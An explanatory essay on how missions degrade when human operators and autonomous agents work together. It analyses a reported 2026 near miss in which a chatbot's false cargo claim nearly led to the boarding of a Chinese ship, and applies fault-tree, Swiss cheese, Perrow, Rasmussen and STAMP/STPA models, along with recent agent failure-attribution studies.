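# How missions degrade or fail through the interaction of human operators and autonomous agents

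## What mission degradation means, with a case from 2026

Militaries, airlines, hospitals and software companies now do part of their work with autonomous systems that choose and carry out steps with some independence, while people direct them, watch them or act on what they produce. This work can go wrong even when each action looked reasonable to whoever took it. *Mission degradation* is a loss of results, safety margin or ability to recover while the work is still going on. *Mission failure* occurs when the goal is lost or the harm exceeds a set limit. Accident investigators have studied the problem in cockpits for decades. With the use of language models, it now also occurs in offices where some people write reports and others act on them.

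A near miss from the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, shows most of the elements of mission degradation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot falsely answered that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Commanders took it for routine intelligence, and the military moved to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and stopped the boarding.

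This whole account rests on four anonymous sources, according to an agency summary in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The many later accounts draw on CNN's report, so their agreement does not corroborate it. Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

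### The chain, link by link

TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo* points out that there is no public information on which checks the military applied before the report reached the people planning the operation. Calling a check "missing" can therefore only mean that it would probably have stopped the error and that no source describes anyone making it.

The chain began when Special Operations Command Pacific, a US headquarters in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists the goods on board. Nobody has suggested that this material was false. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* goes further than the other accounts, reporting that officials returned to the original data at the end and found that the cargo identification did not fit it. If that is right, the military had the evidence against the identification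 from the start.

The chatbot combined the manifest data with open-source material and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. CNN's sources call this a hallucination, meaning false model output presented as fact, but the word covers two different faults. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the chatbot made up its conclusion. Hindustan Times reports that it misidentified the cargo, which could mean it misread a real item. Comparing the answer with the manifest would expose an invented item, but a misread one, such as a machine part with both civil and nuclear uses, would pass that check, and catching it would take someone who knows weapons engineering. In either case, a useful safeguard is for the tool to cite the line of the document that supports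 its claim. Nobody has said whether the tool provided such citations.

The analyst now had the reporting on the manifest and a finished answer, and did not notice that the answer was wrong. The obvious check was to compare the two, and another was to have a colleague with no stake in the answer review it. Operators often accept machine output too readily, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, interprets the case as an example of this. The public facts are about as consistent with an analyst who was hurried, or who checked the answer and missed the error.

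Putting the claim into the standard report format introduced no new mistake, as far as anyone knows, but it probably did more than any other step to move the error along. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that military decision-makers are used to treating that format as reliable. It made a chatbot's answer on one analyst's screen look like the product of collection, comparison and review. Officials discovered the role of AI only at the end, so either the report didn't clearly disclose it or readers missed the disclosure. The report needed to state where the claim came from and how sure the analyst was. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad officers left out this information long before AI. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident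 in the assessment", and harder to see where the data come from.

Commanders received a report that looked like any other. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they saw the chatbot's answer, the question that prompted it or the manifest. They treated the report as accurate and began to prepare. Two sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board. No account describes anyone asking for independent confirmation of the cargo before the aircraft took off.

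Shortly before the operation, officials read the report again, found that AI had helped to produce it and that the cargo identification was wrong, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage. This review is the only check that anyone has described as working, and it was the last one available before armed people would have reached the ship.

### What remains unknown

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, knowing which it was would help little in assessing the tool's accuracy, but it would still matter for judging the analyst.

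The real cargo is also unknown, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the misreading was. Confusing two similar pieces of industrial equipment would be a very different error from seeing evidence of a nuclear programme in a load of furniture, and would point to a different remedy.

The accounts agree that a closer look exposed the error, but none explains what prompted that look, which is the largest gap in them. Keating notes that CNN's report leaves this open. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before they board a foreign ship, the military had a working final barrier and the episode was partly a success, though an expensive one. But if the check happened only because one officer felt uneasy, luck stopped the boarding, and the next false report may get through.

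The ship's name, its destination and the exact date are not public either. Accounts also differ slightly on the report's origin. The senators' letter attributes the distributed intelligence to Special Operations Command Pacific, while most accounts place only the manifest data there and describe the author more loosely as a special operations command analyst. That command and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN, so there is no official account to compare with the sources' account.

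It is also unclear how close the incident came to starting a war. One source used the phrase "almost started a war", and two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, argued in a letter to the president that the near miss could easily have led to one, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Perfil is rightly more cautious, because the public evidence does not show whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

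### The terms, applied to the ship

A *mission* is a task that people and machines carry out together in real conditions, with a goal, a time span and limits on acceptable harm. An *operator* is a person who directs, supervises or acts on the output of an agent during a mission. The analyst was an operator. The commanders were operators too, because they acted on the chatbot's output, although they did not know they were doing so and may never have used the chatbot themselves.

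An *agent* is a software or robotic system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with some independence. Accounts differ on a detail that determines whether the chatbot qualifies. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* quotes CNN's wording, in which the chatbot combined the open-source and secret material. If that means it searched government holdings and selected what to use, it was a modest agent. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the chatbot the combined material, which makes it closer to a text tool.

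The *autonomy level* is how much an agent does between two points at which a person takes part. It was low here, since the analyst was present before and after each use of AI and the chatbot gave no military orders. The low autonomy level did not contain the error, because the one step the chatbot performed was the inference that everything else depended on.

A *handover* is the passing of control or responsibility between operator and agent. In this case, it passed from operator to agent and back twice, once for the question about the cargo and once for the formatting. The term does not cover the analyst passing the finding to the commanders, since that was between people, but something similar happened when the commanders received the finding without its history.

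Whether the mission degraded or failed depends on its goal, and the sources do not describe the orders. If the goal was to seize nuclear components from this one ship, the mission could not have succeeded, because, according to the sources, the ship carried none. A more sensible reading is that the military wanted to stop weapons cargo without boarding innocent ships or starting a fight with China. On that reading, the mission degraded but did not fail.

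The mission lost almost all of its safety margin, which was more serious than the wasted fuel and flying hours, though The Maritime Executive calls the outcome merely a misuse of resources. The analyst could have stopped the error when the chatbot's answer first appeared, and so could anyone who handled the report afterwards. By the time aircraft were up and boarding teams were preparing, very few chances to stop it remained, and no one in command knew this.

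A mission has failed, rather than degraded, when its goal is lost or its harm limit is exceeded. The size of the error does not determine which has happened. The intelligence report would have been just as false if a boarding had taken place.

Two rates help describe this in numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of an agent's errors that people or other systems find and repair before harm results. The *monitoring rate* is the share of an agent's actions that the operator checks. The error in the ship case would count as caught because officials found it in time, but it would count the same if an analyst had spotted it within a minute. A mission can therefore have a high catch rate even if its errors are repeatedly found only at the last review before disaster.

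### Was the analyst's step acceptable?

A *locally acceptable action* is consistent with the rules, training and information available at the time to whoever takes it. The analyst's step consisted of three actions: asking a chatbot, having AI format the answer, and sending out the result.

Asking a chatbot was very likely acceptable. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy", with a memo that called for giving AI models to the department's three million personnel, at all classification levels. According to TechRadar, the department later reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, one of its AI services, and had entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. An analyst who asked a chatbot a question was doing what the leadership wanted. But if the tool was a public commercial one and the analyst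 typed secret signals intelligence into it, that would ordinarily be a security breach, however good the answer was. The formatting is also hard to fault, unless it involved the same kind of breach.

Sending the result out is the difficult part. In the analyst's defence, different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and no single standard exists for verifying their output, officials told CNN, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some intelligence officials also said that the rapid adoption of AI pressures analysts to deliver faster. An analyst who checked little under those conditions may not have broken any written rule about AI.

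Even without a common standard, the analyst's own command may have had one, but no account describes its rules. Analysts also had professional duties before chatbots existed. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons appeal to these duties in their letter, writing that strong tradecraft standards (the working methods of the profession) should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No organisation could literally meet that requirement, since no check catches everything. It is hard to object to a weaker requirement that somebody should read the record supporting a claim before anyone sends armed people towards a Chinese ship because of it.

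So asking the question and formatting the answer probably pass, but sending it probably does not, unless the analyst compared the answer with the manifest and missed the error. The commanders have a better case because they received a document in the normal form and had no visible reason to doubt it. A claim this grave may still call for a second source, whatever its format, but that depends on the commanders' training and standing orders, about which nothing is public.

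The definition leaves out common habit because, if habit set the standard, every unchecked report would count as acceptable in a unit where nobody checked anything.

### Sudden faults and slow losses

The chatbot's wrong answer was a sudden fault. Such faults usually occur at a specific time and place, and an investigator with decent logs can find both.

Other losses build up gradually. Between the analyst's question and the aircraft's take-off, people gave the claim more credence each time it was passed on, although the evidence for it stayed the same. The accounts give no times, so this may have taken hours or days, but the same process can take minutes in a cockpit. One of CNN's sources said "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster", which is fair, although the report would still have been false if it had taken longer to produce.

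Over months, operators can become less careful about checking. *Drift* is a slow movement of practice or behaviour away from its original standard, in steps too small to raise an alarm. It is often driven by a *feedback loop*, a chain of effects in which a change in the operator or agent leads to effects that strengthen or weaken that change. For example, an analyst who finds a chatbot right ten times in a row may check the eleventh answer less carefully. She then finds fewer errors, which gives her even less reason to check the twelfth. Over years, she may lose the skill that checking requires.

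Drift may have contributed to the ship case. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, and several thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. These are impressions from unnamed people. Showing drift would require comparing how much analysts checked before the tools arrived with how much they check now, and nobody has published those measurements. An investigation that stops at the chatbot's wrong answer won't make that comparison. The senators do ask about the longer period. In a letter that cites both the ship case and reports of outdated data behind a US strike at Minab in Iran, they ask whether the agencies put speed of adoption ahead of effective governance.

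Cases like this have three competing explanations. Either one part was faulty, whether chatbot or analyst, or the organisation lost control of the whole system, or the failure lay in how people and machines worked together. These explanations imply different answers to five disputed questions. Three are about how missions fail: whether they fail when every step was acceptable, whether small errors accumulate or someone corrects them, and whether operators correct agents or adapt to them. The other two are whether *component-level evaluation* (testing the agent or the operator alone) can replace *system-level evaluation* (testing both together and scoring the mission's outcome), and which safeguards reduce the risk rather than move it elsewhere.

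## The view that a faulty part is to blame

The simplest explanation of the ship case starts with the chatbot's wrong answer. On this view, one part of the system, either an agent or a person, failed at its task, and that failure caused the problems that followed.

This view is attractive for practical reasons. People who work backwards from a bad outcome can usually find an early error, and engineers can often fix an error that is traced to a specific time and place. The fix then protects every later mission that uses the same part.

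Agents also improve. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected repeatable failures from language-model agents doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker agent, produced 21 usable failures on 20 tasks that it attempted several times each. Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent, produced no usable failures in 210 attempts at 70 tasks, including those 20. It still failed about 8% of its first attempts, but the same failure hardly ever recurred on a rerun. Sporadic failures like these are hard to fix at the source, so somebody has to catch them, and the faulty-part view has well-developed tools for planning how to do so.

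### Fault trees and layered defences

A *fault tree* is a diagram that starts from the outcome an engineer wants to avoid. The events that could produce that outcome go below it, then the events that could produce those, down to basic events with a known or estimated probability. The levels connect through OR gates, where any one of the events below is enough to produce the event above, and AND gates, where all of them have to happen.

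For the ship, the top event would be an armed boarding because of a false claim. It sits above an AND gate, since it happens only if a false claim arises, the analyst misses it, and everyone after the analyst misses it too. The false claim sits above an OR gate, since the chatbot could either invent an item of cargo or misread a real one. If the basic events are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, and an OR gate roughly adds them as long as they are small. If inventions occur in 1% of answers and misreadings in 2%, about 3% of answers are false. If the analyst misses one false answer in ten, about 0.3% of answers are false and get past the analyst. The tree also shows which events could cause the disaster on their own, and those usually deserve attention first.

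James Reason, a British psychologist, illustrated the same idea with slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the harm, and each has holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes a version in which the holes open and close at random, and harm occurs when they line up. Reason distinguished two kinds of hole, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* explains. *Active failures* are errors or violations by people doing the work, such as an analyst who sends out an unchecked answer. *Latent failures* come from management or design and can go unnoticed for years. The lack of a common standard for verifying AI output would be one.

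Reason looked beyond the person nearest the accident. According to *It is time to talk about people*, he contrasted the "person approach", which blames that person, with a "system approach", which expects people to make errors and looks at everything that contributed. His model still belongs here because it explains an accident by the weaknesses of separate barriers. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* puts it in the same class as Heinrich's domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next.

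### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an agent errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of cases (0.05 × 0.10) go wrong unnoticed, a tenfold improvement over having no reviewer. A second, equally good reviewer working independently would reduce this to 0.05%. Engineers like redundancy because adding a mediocre check is often much cheaper than building a part that almost never fails.

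If the reviewer reads the agent's own summary instead of the underlying record, and therefore misses 60% of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors rises sixfold, from 0.5% to 3% (0.05 × 0.60). Getting back to 0.5% by improving the agent alone would require cutting its error rate from 5% to about 0.8%.

The multiplication is correct in both cases, but the miss rate used must be the chance that the reviewer misses an error *given that this agent made it*. The independence assumption is that this chance equals the miss rate from a separate test of the reviewer. That assumption can fail even when the reviewer never sees the agent's summary. Suppose a reviewer catches every easy error and no hard ones, and so scored a 10% miss rate on a test where one error in ten was hard. If the agent makes only hard errors, the reviewer catches none of them, and the full 5% get through.

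*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides measured miss rates for six language models that judged whether recorded agent runs had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 8% of the failed runs in which an agent operated a computer terminal, but 68% of those in which an agent repaired software. No single miss rate describes this reviewer, even though it had the same kind of instructions for both tasks. GPT-5.5 missed only 18% of the failed software runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged more than half of the good ones. If 5% of runs were bad, it would catch 41 real failures per thousand runs and raise about 520 false alarms.

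Using a different model as the reviewer helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another, at least about double the baselines. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, so better models may not make better independent checks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had a mean correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

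In these three studies, models answered the same questions separately rather than checking each other's work. A reviewer that has the source documents could do better than the correlations suggest, but I expect one that sees only a confidently worded summary to do worse.

A defender of the faulty-part view can account for this in the fault tree by adding a shared cause, or by setting the reviewer's miss rate at 60% instead of 10%. That corrects the calculation but doesn't identify a faulty part. The same reviewer misses 10% of errors with the record and 60% with the summary. If the agent's error rate hasn't changed either, neither part has become faulty, and six times as many errors get through because of how somebody connected them. The view therefore works well where checks are close to independent, and poorly where they share information. In the ship case, the commanders' information came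 entirely from the report they were supposed to judge.

### Root mistakes in long agent runs

If failures start with a faulty part, an investigator should be able to find the fault in a record of the run. Rahman and colleagues looked for such faults in 2,518 runs by language-model agents: 1,851 on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on bioinformatics. They counted a step as a mistake if the agent made a decision that changed something, the decision was wrong on the evidence then available, and it took the task away from any path to a solution.

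Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed fairly well on where the mistake was (kappa was 0.73, with 1 being perfect agreement and 0 being chance). For the terminal and software runs, the team also checked labels for every step against existing datasets, which gave 6,967 mistakes. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted these into *root* mistakes, which were new, and *cascades*, which followed from an earlier mistake.

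Weighting the published share for each type of mistake by its frequency gives an estimate that about 45% of mistakes were root causes. Invalid commands and other faulty actions were the most common type, but only 35% of them were root causes, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. This favours the faulty-part view because it suggests that many of the apparent faults late in a run result from earlier ones. Another finding also supports the view: a software agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. However, hard tasks would also make mistakes cluster, so one error causing the next may not account for the whole increase.

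The root labels are less reliable than the first-mistake labels. A second model agreed only moderately with the first on which mistakes were roots (a kappa of 0.64), and both were Gemini models, so some of their agreement may come from shared errors. The human labels were not entirely independent of machines either, because the annotation screen for the bioinformatics runs showed people a language model's suggestions, with instructions to verify each step themselves.

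The larger problem for the view is that people could not identify a single first mistake in 588 runs, about 43% of those that failed. "Usually" therefore overstates how often these agents' failures can be traced to an initial error. Another 343 runs contained a first mistake but still solved the task.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, and then used it to choose the most promising of several complete runs at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one terminal benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a software benchmark. These useful gains came from discarding bad runs, which does not require knowing where they went wrong. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether repairing the steps Scout identified would improve results.

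In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) give a reason to want that test before accepting the labels as causes. They argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. To do that, someone has to return to the point in question, change one thing and let the agent continue.

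Canale and Soulis did this with 62 of their repeatable failures. They restored the simulated office to its state just before a chosen step, replaced the agent's action with one proposed by another model, and had the same agent continue from there five times. Because an agent may succeed on a second try without help, they subtracted its success rate when it repeated its original action from the same point. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points and the weakest by 32.3. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model, and Canale and Soulis note that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

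This is the best evidence here that a located mistake can be worth fixing, but the test conditions favored the view that a faulty part is to blame, because they excluded sporadic failures and runs in which the agent ran out of steps. The agents were also small models. Diagnosing a failure well afterwards did not guarantee diagnosing it in time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could see the whole failed run, but 30.6 when it had to intervene during the run without knowing how it would end. Three other models showed no clear gap.

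In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) applied a stricter test to simulated airline and retail customer service. They looked for a step where the agent changed the database in a way that made the goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. In most failures, the agent stopped while the task was still possible. Stopping early is a fault in the agent, and perhaps an easy one to repair, but there is no earlier mistaken step to find.

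### Where the investigator stops

The main objection to the faulty-part view is that an investigator can always ask what came before the fault. The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen argued in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding an accident's causes afterwards depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", a practical decision about when to end the analysis. Rasmussen also observed that investigators typically stop at an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver, and conclude that it was the root cause. Dekker (2002), in *The Field Guide*, a handbook on investigating human error, goes further and denies that root or primary causes exist.

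The same difficulty appears in work on software agents. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), a method for assigning blame in failed runs, one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the wrong count. *DeFA* attributes the failure to step 16. *HPFA* (2026), another method, defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction could rescue the result. Under that definition, the root cause of the same failure would be step 12 if a better retrieval there would have corrected the count.

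Canale and Soulis answer this well with the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. They accept either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40, because an operator cares whether the correction works. On their view, an investigator doesn't need to find the one true cause and can stop at any point where a change would prevent the failure. Other people can then test whether that change works.

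I think this answers the philosophical half of the objection, but the practical half remains because a fix can "work" in two senses. Correcting the refund at step 40 resolves one customer's case, while getting the agent to read the policy could also prevent the next wrong refund. Both fixes succeed in a replay of a single run, so someone has to try them on new cases and count the failures to tell them apart.

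Outside software, even the replay is rarely possible. Nobody can rerun the Middle East incident from the moment before the analyst asked about the cargo. An investigator could blame the chatbot and require it to cite the manifest, or blame the report format and require reports to state the source of each claim. Either change would probably have prevented this near miss. But citing the manifest does nothing about a false claim from a human source, and stating sources helps only if someone reads them, so the better fix depends on which errors occur in the future.

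## The view that control of the whole system is lost

In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. The approach chart labelled it R, so the pilot typed R into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nancy Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) lists seven explanations for that keystroke, including that the pilot did not verify the new course, that the chart and the computer used different labels, and that there was no world standard for navigation data. Each explanation fully accounts for what happened, so which one is called the cause depends largely on who is choosing.

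Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, asks which controls should have kept the aircraft away from the mountains and why they were inadequate, rather than choosing between the other explanations. On this view, a mission fails when people lose control of how its parts act together. A faulty part may contribute but isn't necessary.

### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson's clearest example comes from a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled both the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it leave every setting alone and sound an alarm if anything in the plant went wrong. One day, the computer had just added catalyst and was beginning to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it sounded the alarm and kept the water at its current low rate. The reactor overheated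 and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

The computer did what its specification required, and more reliable parts would not have helped. The plant needed a rule requiring the computer to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, but nobody had written one.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a case closer to a mission with an autonomous agent. In a planned test, a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the weapons software could substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

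The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term *system accident* for accidents that arise from interactions between parts. Most of his examples begin with several small failures, each harmless alone. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, describes four such failures at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made the situation worse, and over half the reactor core melted.

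According to Perrow, two properties make a system prone to such accidents. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack, so nobody can delay a step, change the order or find a substitute. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it breaks people can see why. A university is complex, but another teacher can stand in for an absent one, so it is loosely coupled. A missile crew with seconds to decide, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, has almost no slack. In the ship case, officials still had enough slack to reread the report after the aircraft had taken off.

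Perrow could not solve the problem of who should control a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling requires central authority, because only people at the top can see the whole system and respond at once, but complexity requires local authority, because only the people closest to the work can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. Letting a fast agent make the decisions doesn't remove this conflict, and it probably tightens the coupling, because the agent's errors take effect sooner.

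Perrow called these accidents "normal" because such a system will eventually produce one however hard people try to prevent it, and he concluded that society should abandon or radically redesign the most dangerous systems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that this is too pessimistic. It accepts his point that backup equipment adds complexity and can itself cause accidents, but objects that he considers no other remedy. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because engineers loosened its coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes.

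Perrow's theory is also largely compatible with the faulty-part view. *Accidents, Normal* describes system accidents as rare and single-component failures as far more common.

### Pressure towards the edge of safe work

Complexity and coupling describe a system at one moment, but safety margins also shrink over time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes work as taking place inside three boundaries. The company goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push the work away from the first boundary to save money, and workers push it away from the second to save effort, so both move it towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they do their jobs, and the variations that save money or effort tend to last.

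Rasmussen's main example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier. Others let too many passengers board or tolerated overloaded trucks. Managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure. These people worked in different places at different times, each trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how much of the safety margin the others had used.

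Rasmussen argues that the barriers weaken together because the same pressure acts on all of them, whereas in the Swiss cheese model, holes in the barriers open and close at random. The weakening goes unnoticed because breaching one of several barriers has no immediate effect. For example, an analyst who stops comparing a chatbot's answers with the source documents suffers no consequence as long as somebody else catches the errors, but that person may also be checking less, assuming the analyst has already checked. Treating the checks as independent then underestimates the risk, and the underestimate grows as the mission continues without an accident.

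On this view, removing the "root cause" of an accident may only postpone the next one. Leveson makes this argument about Bhopal, the Indian chemical plant where a gas leak killed thousands of people in December 1984. To cut costs, managers had switched off refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced staff. Investigators could point to a maintenance worker's omission, but a similar leak had occurred the year before. Leveson argues that something else would have set off the disaster if the worker had done the job correctly.

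Leveson quotes the safety researcher David Woods, who wrote in 2000 of a "drift toward failure as planned defenses erode". Sidney Dekker later wrote a book called *Drift into Failure*. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* traces the idea to Rasmussen's model. Each step saves money or effort, and its success makes the next one look reasonable, so a system can drift toward failure without anyone making a reckless decision.

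Rasmussen was sceptical of two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. People tend to use up a wider margin, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and campaigns work only while somebody keeps up the pressure. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel", so this approach requires good information.

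### The control loop

Leveson turned these ideas into a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. Its basic unit is a loop in which a *controller*, either a person or a computer, tries to keep a process within limits. The controller takes *control actions* that change the process and receives *feedback* about the process's state. It uses the feedback to update its *process model*, which represents the current state and how the process will respond, and uses that model to choose its actions. The model may contain only one or two variables, as a thermostat's does, or a great many, as an air traffic controller's does.

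Control requires a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of it and a way to observe it. A controller can lose any of these without a part breaking. At Three Mile Island, the instruments showed that a command had reached a valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had moved. This made their model of the process wrong, which led them to wrong decisions even when their reasoning was sound.

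A person who supervises an agent needs two models, one of the process and one of the agent. The Navy pilot knew where the target was but did not know that the software could swap missiles. Leveson adds that software that only gives advice still controls the process indirectly, as the chatbot did in the ship case, and she rejects the common argument that such software is not critical to safety.

Control loops are also layered, since managers control operators and regulators control companies. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) examines these layers in the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance. They thought it was warming up too slowly and added heat, but the control system didn't show them how fast the temperature was rising, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect hot spots. They and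 the designers also believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid being heated. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The protection devices worked as designed until the reactor burst, so the outdated belief matters more here than any broken part.

### A worked example: the drone and its fuel

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the model before anything goes wrong. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, identify control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each one.

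Take a reconnaissance drone that proposes changes to its route, which an operator approves or rejects. One loss is a crash, and one hazard is a route that leaves the drone without enough fuel to get home. The operator is the controller, the approval is the control action, and the fuel reading is part of the feedback. Thomas (2013) lists four ways in which a control action can be hazardous:

| Unsafe control action | Example with the drone |
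|---|---|
| Not given | The drone asks to fly around a storm. The operator is busy with another aircraft and never answers. |
| Wrongly given | The operator approves a route that needs more fuel than the drone has. |
| Given too early or too late | The operator approves a shortcut after the drone has passed the turn, so it has to double back. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The operator allows the drone to circle over a valley until further notice, and forgets to cancel as the fuel runs down. |

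The last kind only applies to actions that continue over time, such as braking or a standing permission, and not to a single approval.

The fuel hazard can arise even if the operator calculates correctly. Suppose the drone burns 0.2 litres a minute and must land with at least 3 litres in reserve. It proposes a route that will take 80 minutes, including the flight home, and the operator's screen shows 20 litres. The flight needs 16 litres, which leaves 4, so the operator approves it. But the data link is slow and the reading is ten minutes old. The drone has burned another 2 litres since then, so it will land with only 2 litres, which is less than the required reserve.

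If the drone burns *b* litres a minute and the reading is *d* minutes old, the fuel shown on the screen is too high by *b* × *d* litres. Approval is unsafe whenever this error is larger than the margin, which is the fuel shown minus the fuel needed for the flight and the reserve. Here the margin was 1 litre and the error was 2 litres. A headwind would make the shortfall worse because the drone would burn more fuel than the operator assumes.

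An investigator would struggle to find a faulty part. The gauge was accurate when it took the reading, and the link may have been as fast as specified. If the designers left the fuel reserve to the operator, the planning software might only have to get the drone home with some fuel left, which it would do. The approval was locally acceptable, since it was consistent with the operator's rules and the information the operator had, but it still broke a safety limit.

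Engineers can use STPA to turn this scenario into requirements. The screen could show the age of the reading, but a busy operator would still have to correct for it. A stronger requirement would have the drone check the reserve against its own current reading just before it turns, and reject the route if there is too little fuel. Engineers could also block every approval based on an old reading, but then a bad link might stop the drone from flying around a storm, which is the first hazard in the table. Writing down both hazards before the flight exposes this conflict. A fault tree could also include a stale fuel reading, but only if someone thought to add it.

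### A 2025 method for people and agents

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) starts from the points where information passes between a person and a machine, whereas STPA looks for unsafe commands. "Left shifting" means doing this analysis early in development, when changes are cheap.

In this method, analysts draw the person and the machine as two parallel loops, each of which observes, orients itself, decides and acts. They mark every point where one loop passes something to the other and apply general lists of failures to each point. They then adapt the failures to the specific system and trace their causes and effects through the diagram. One list covers whether the person uses the output as intended, misuses it, abuses it or ignores it. The other covers the machine's accuracy, bias, variability,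 stability, handling of uncertainty and robustness.

The worked example is an invented air traffic control tool, although the abstract describes an assistant for a command-and-control system. The tool recommends a landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The example draws on a real incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, the tool recommends an order that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start to ignore the tool or accept its advice without understanding it. Working backwards, Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes. The tool may receive data at the edge of what it can handle, or its recommended order may keep changing in response to small changes in the input.

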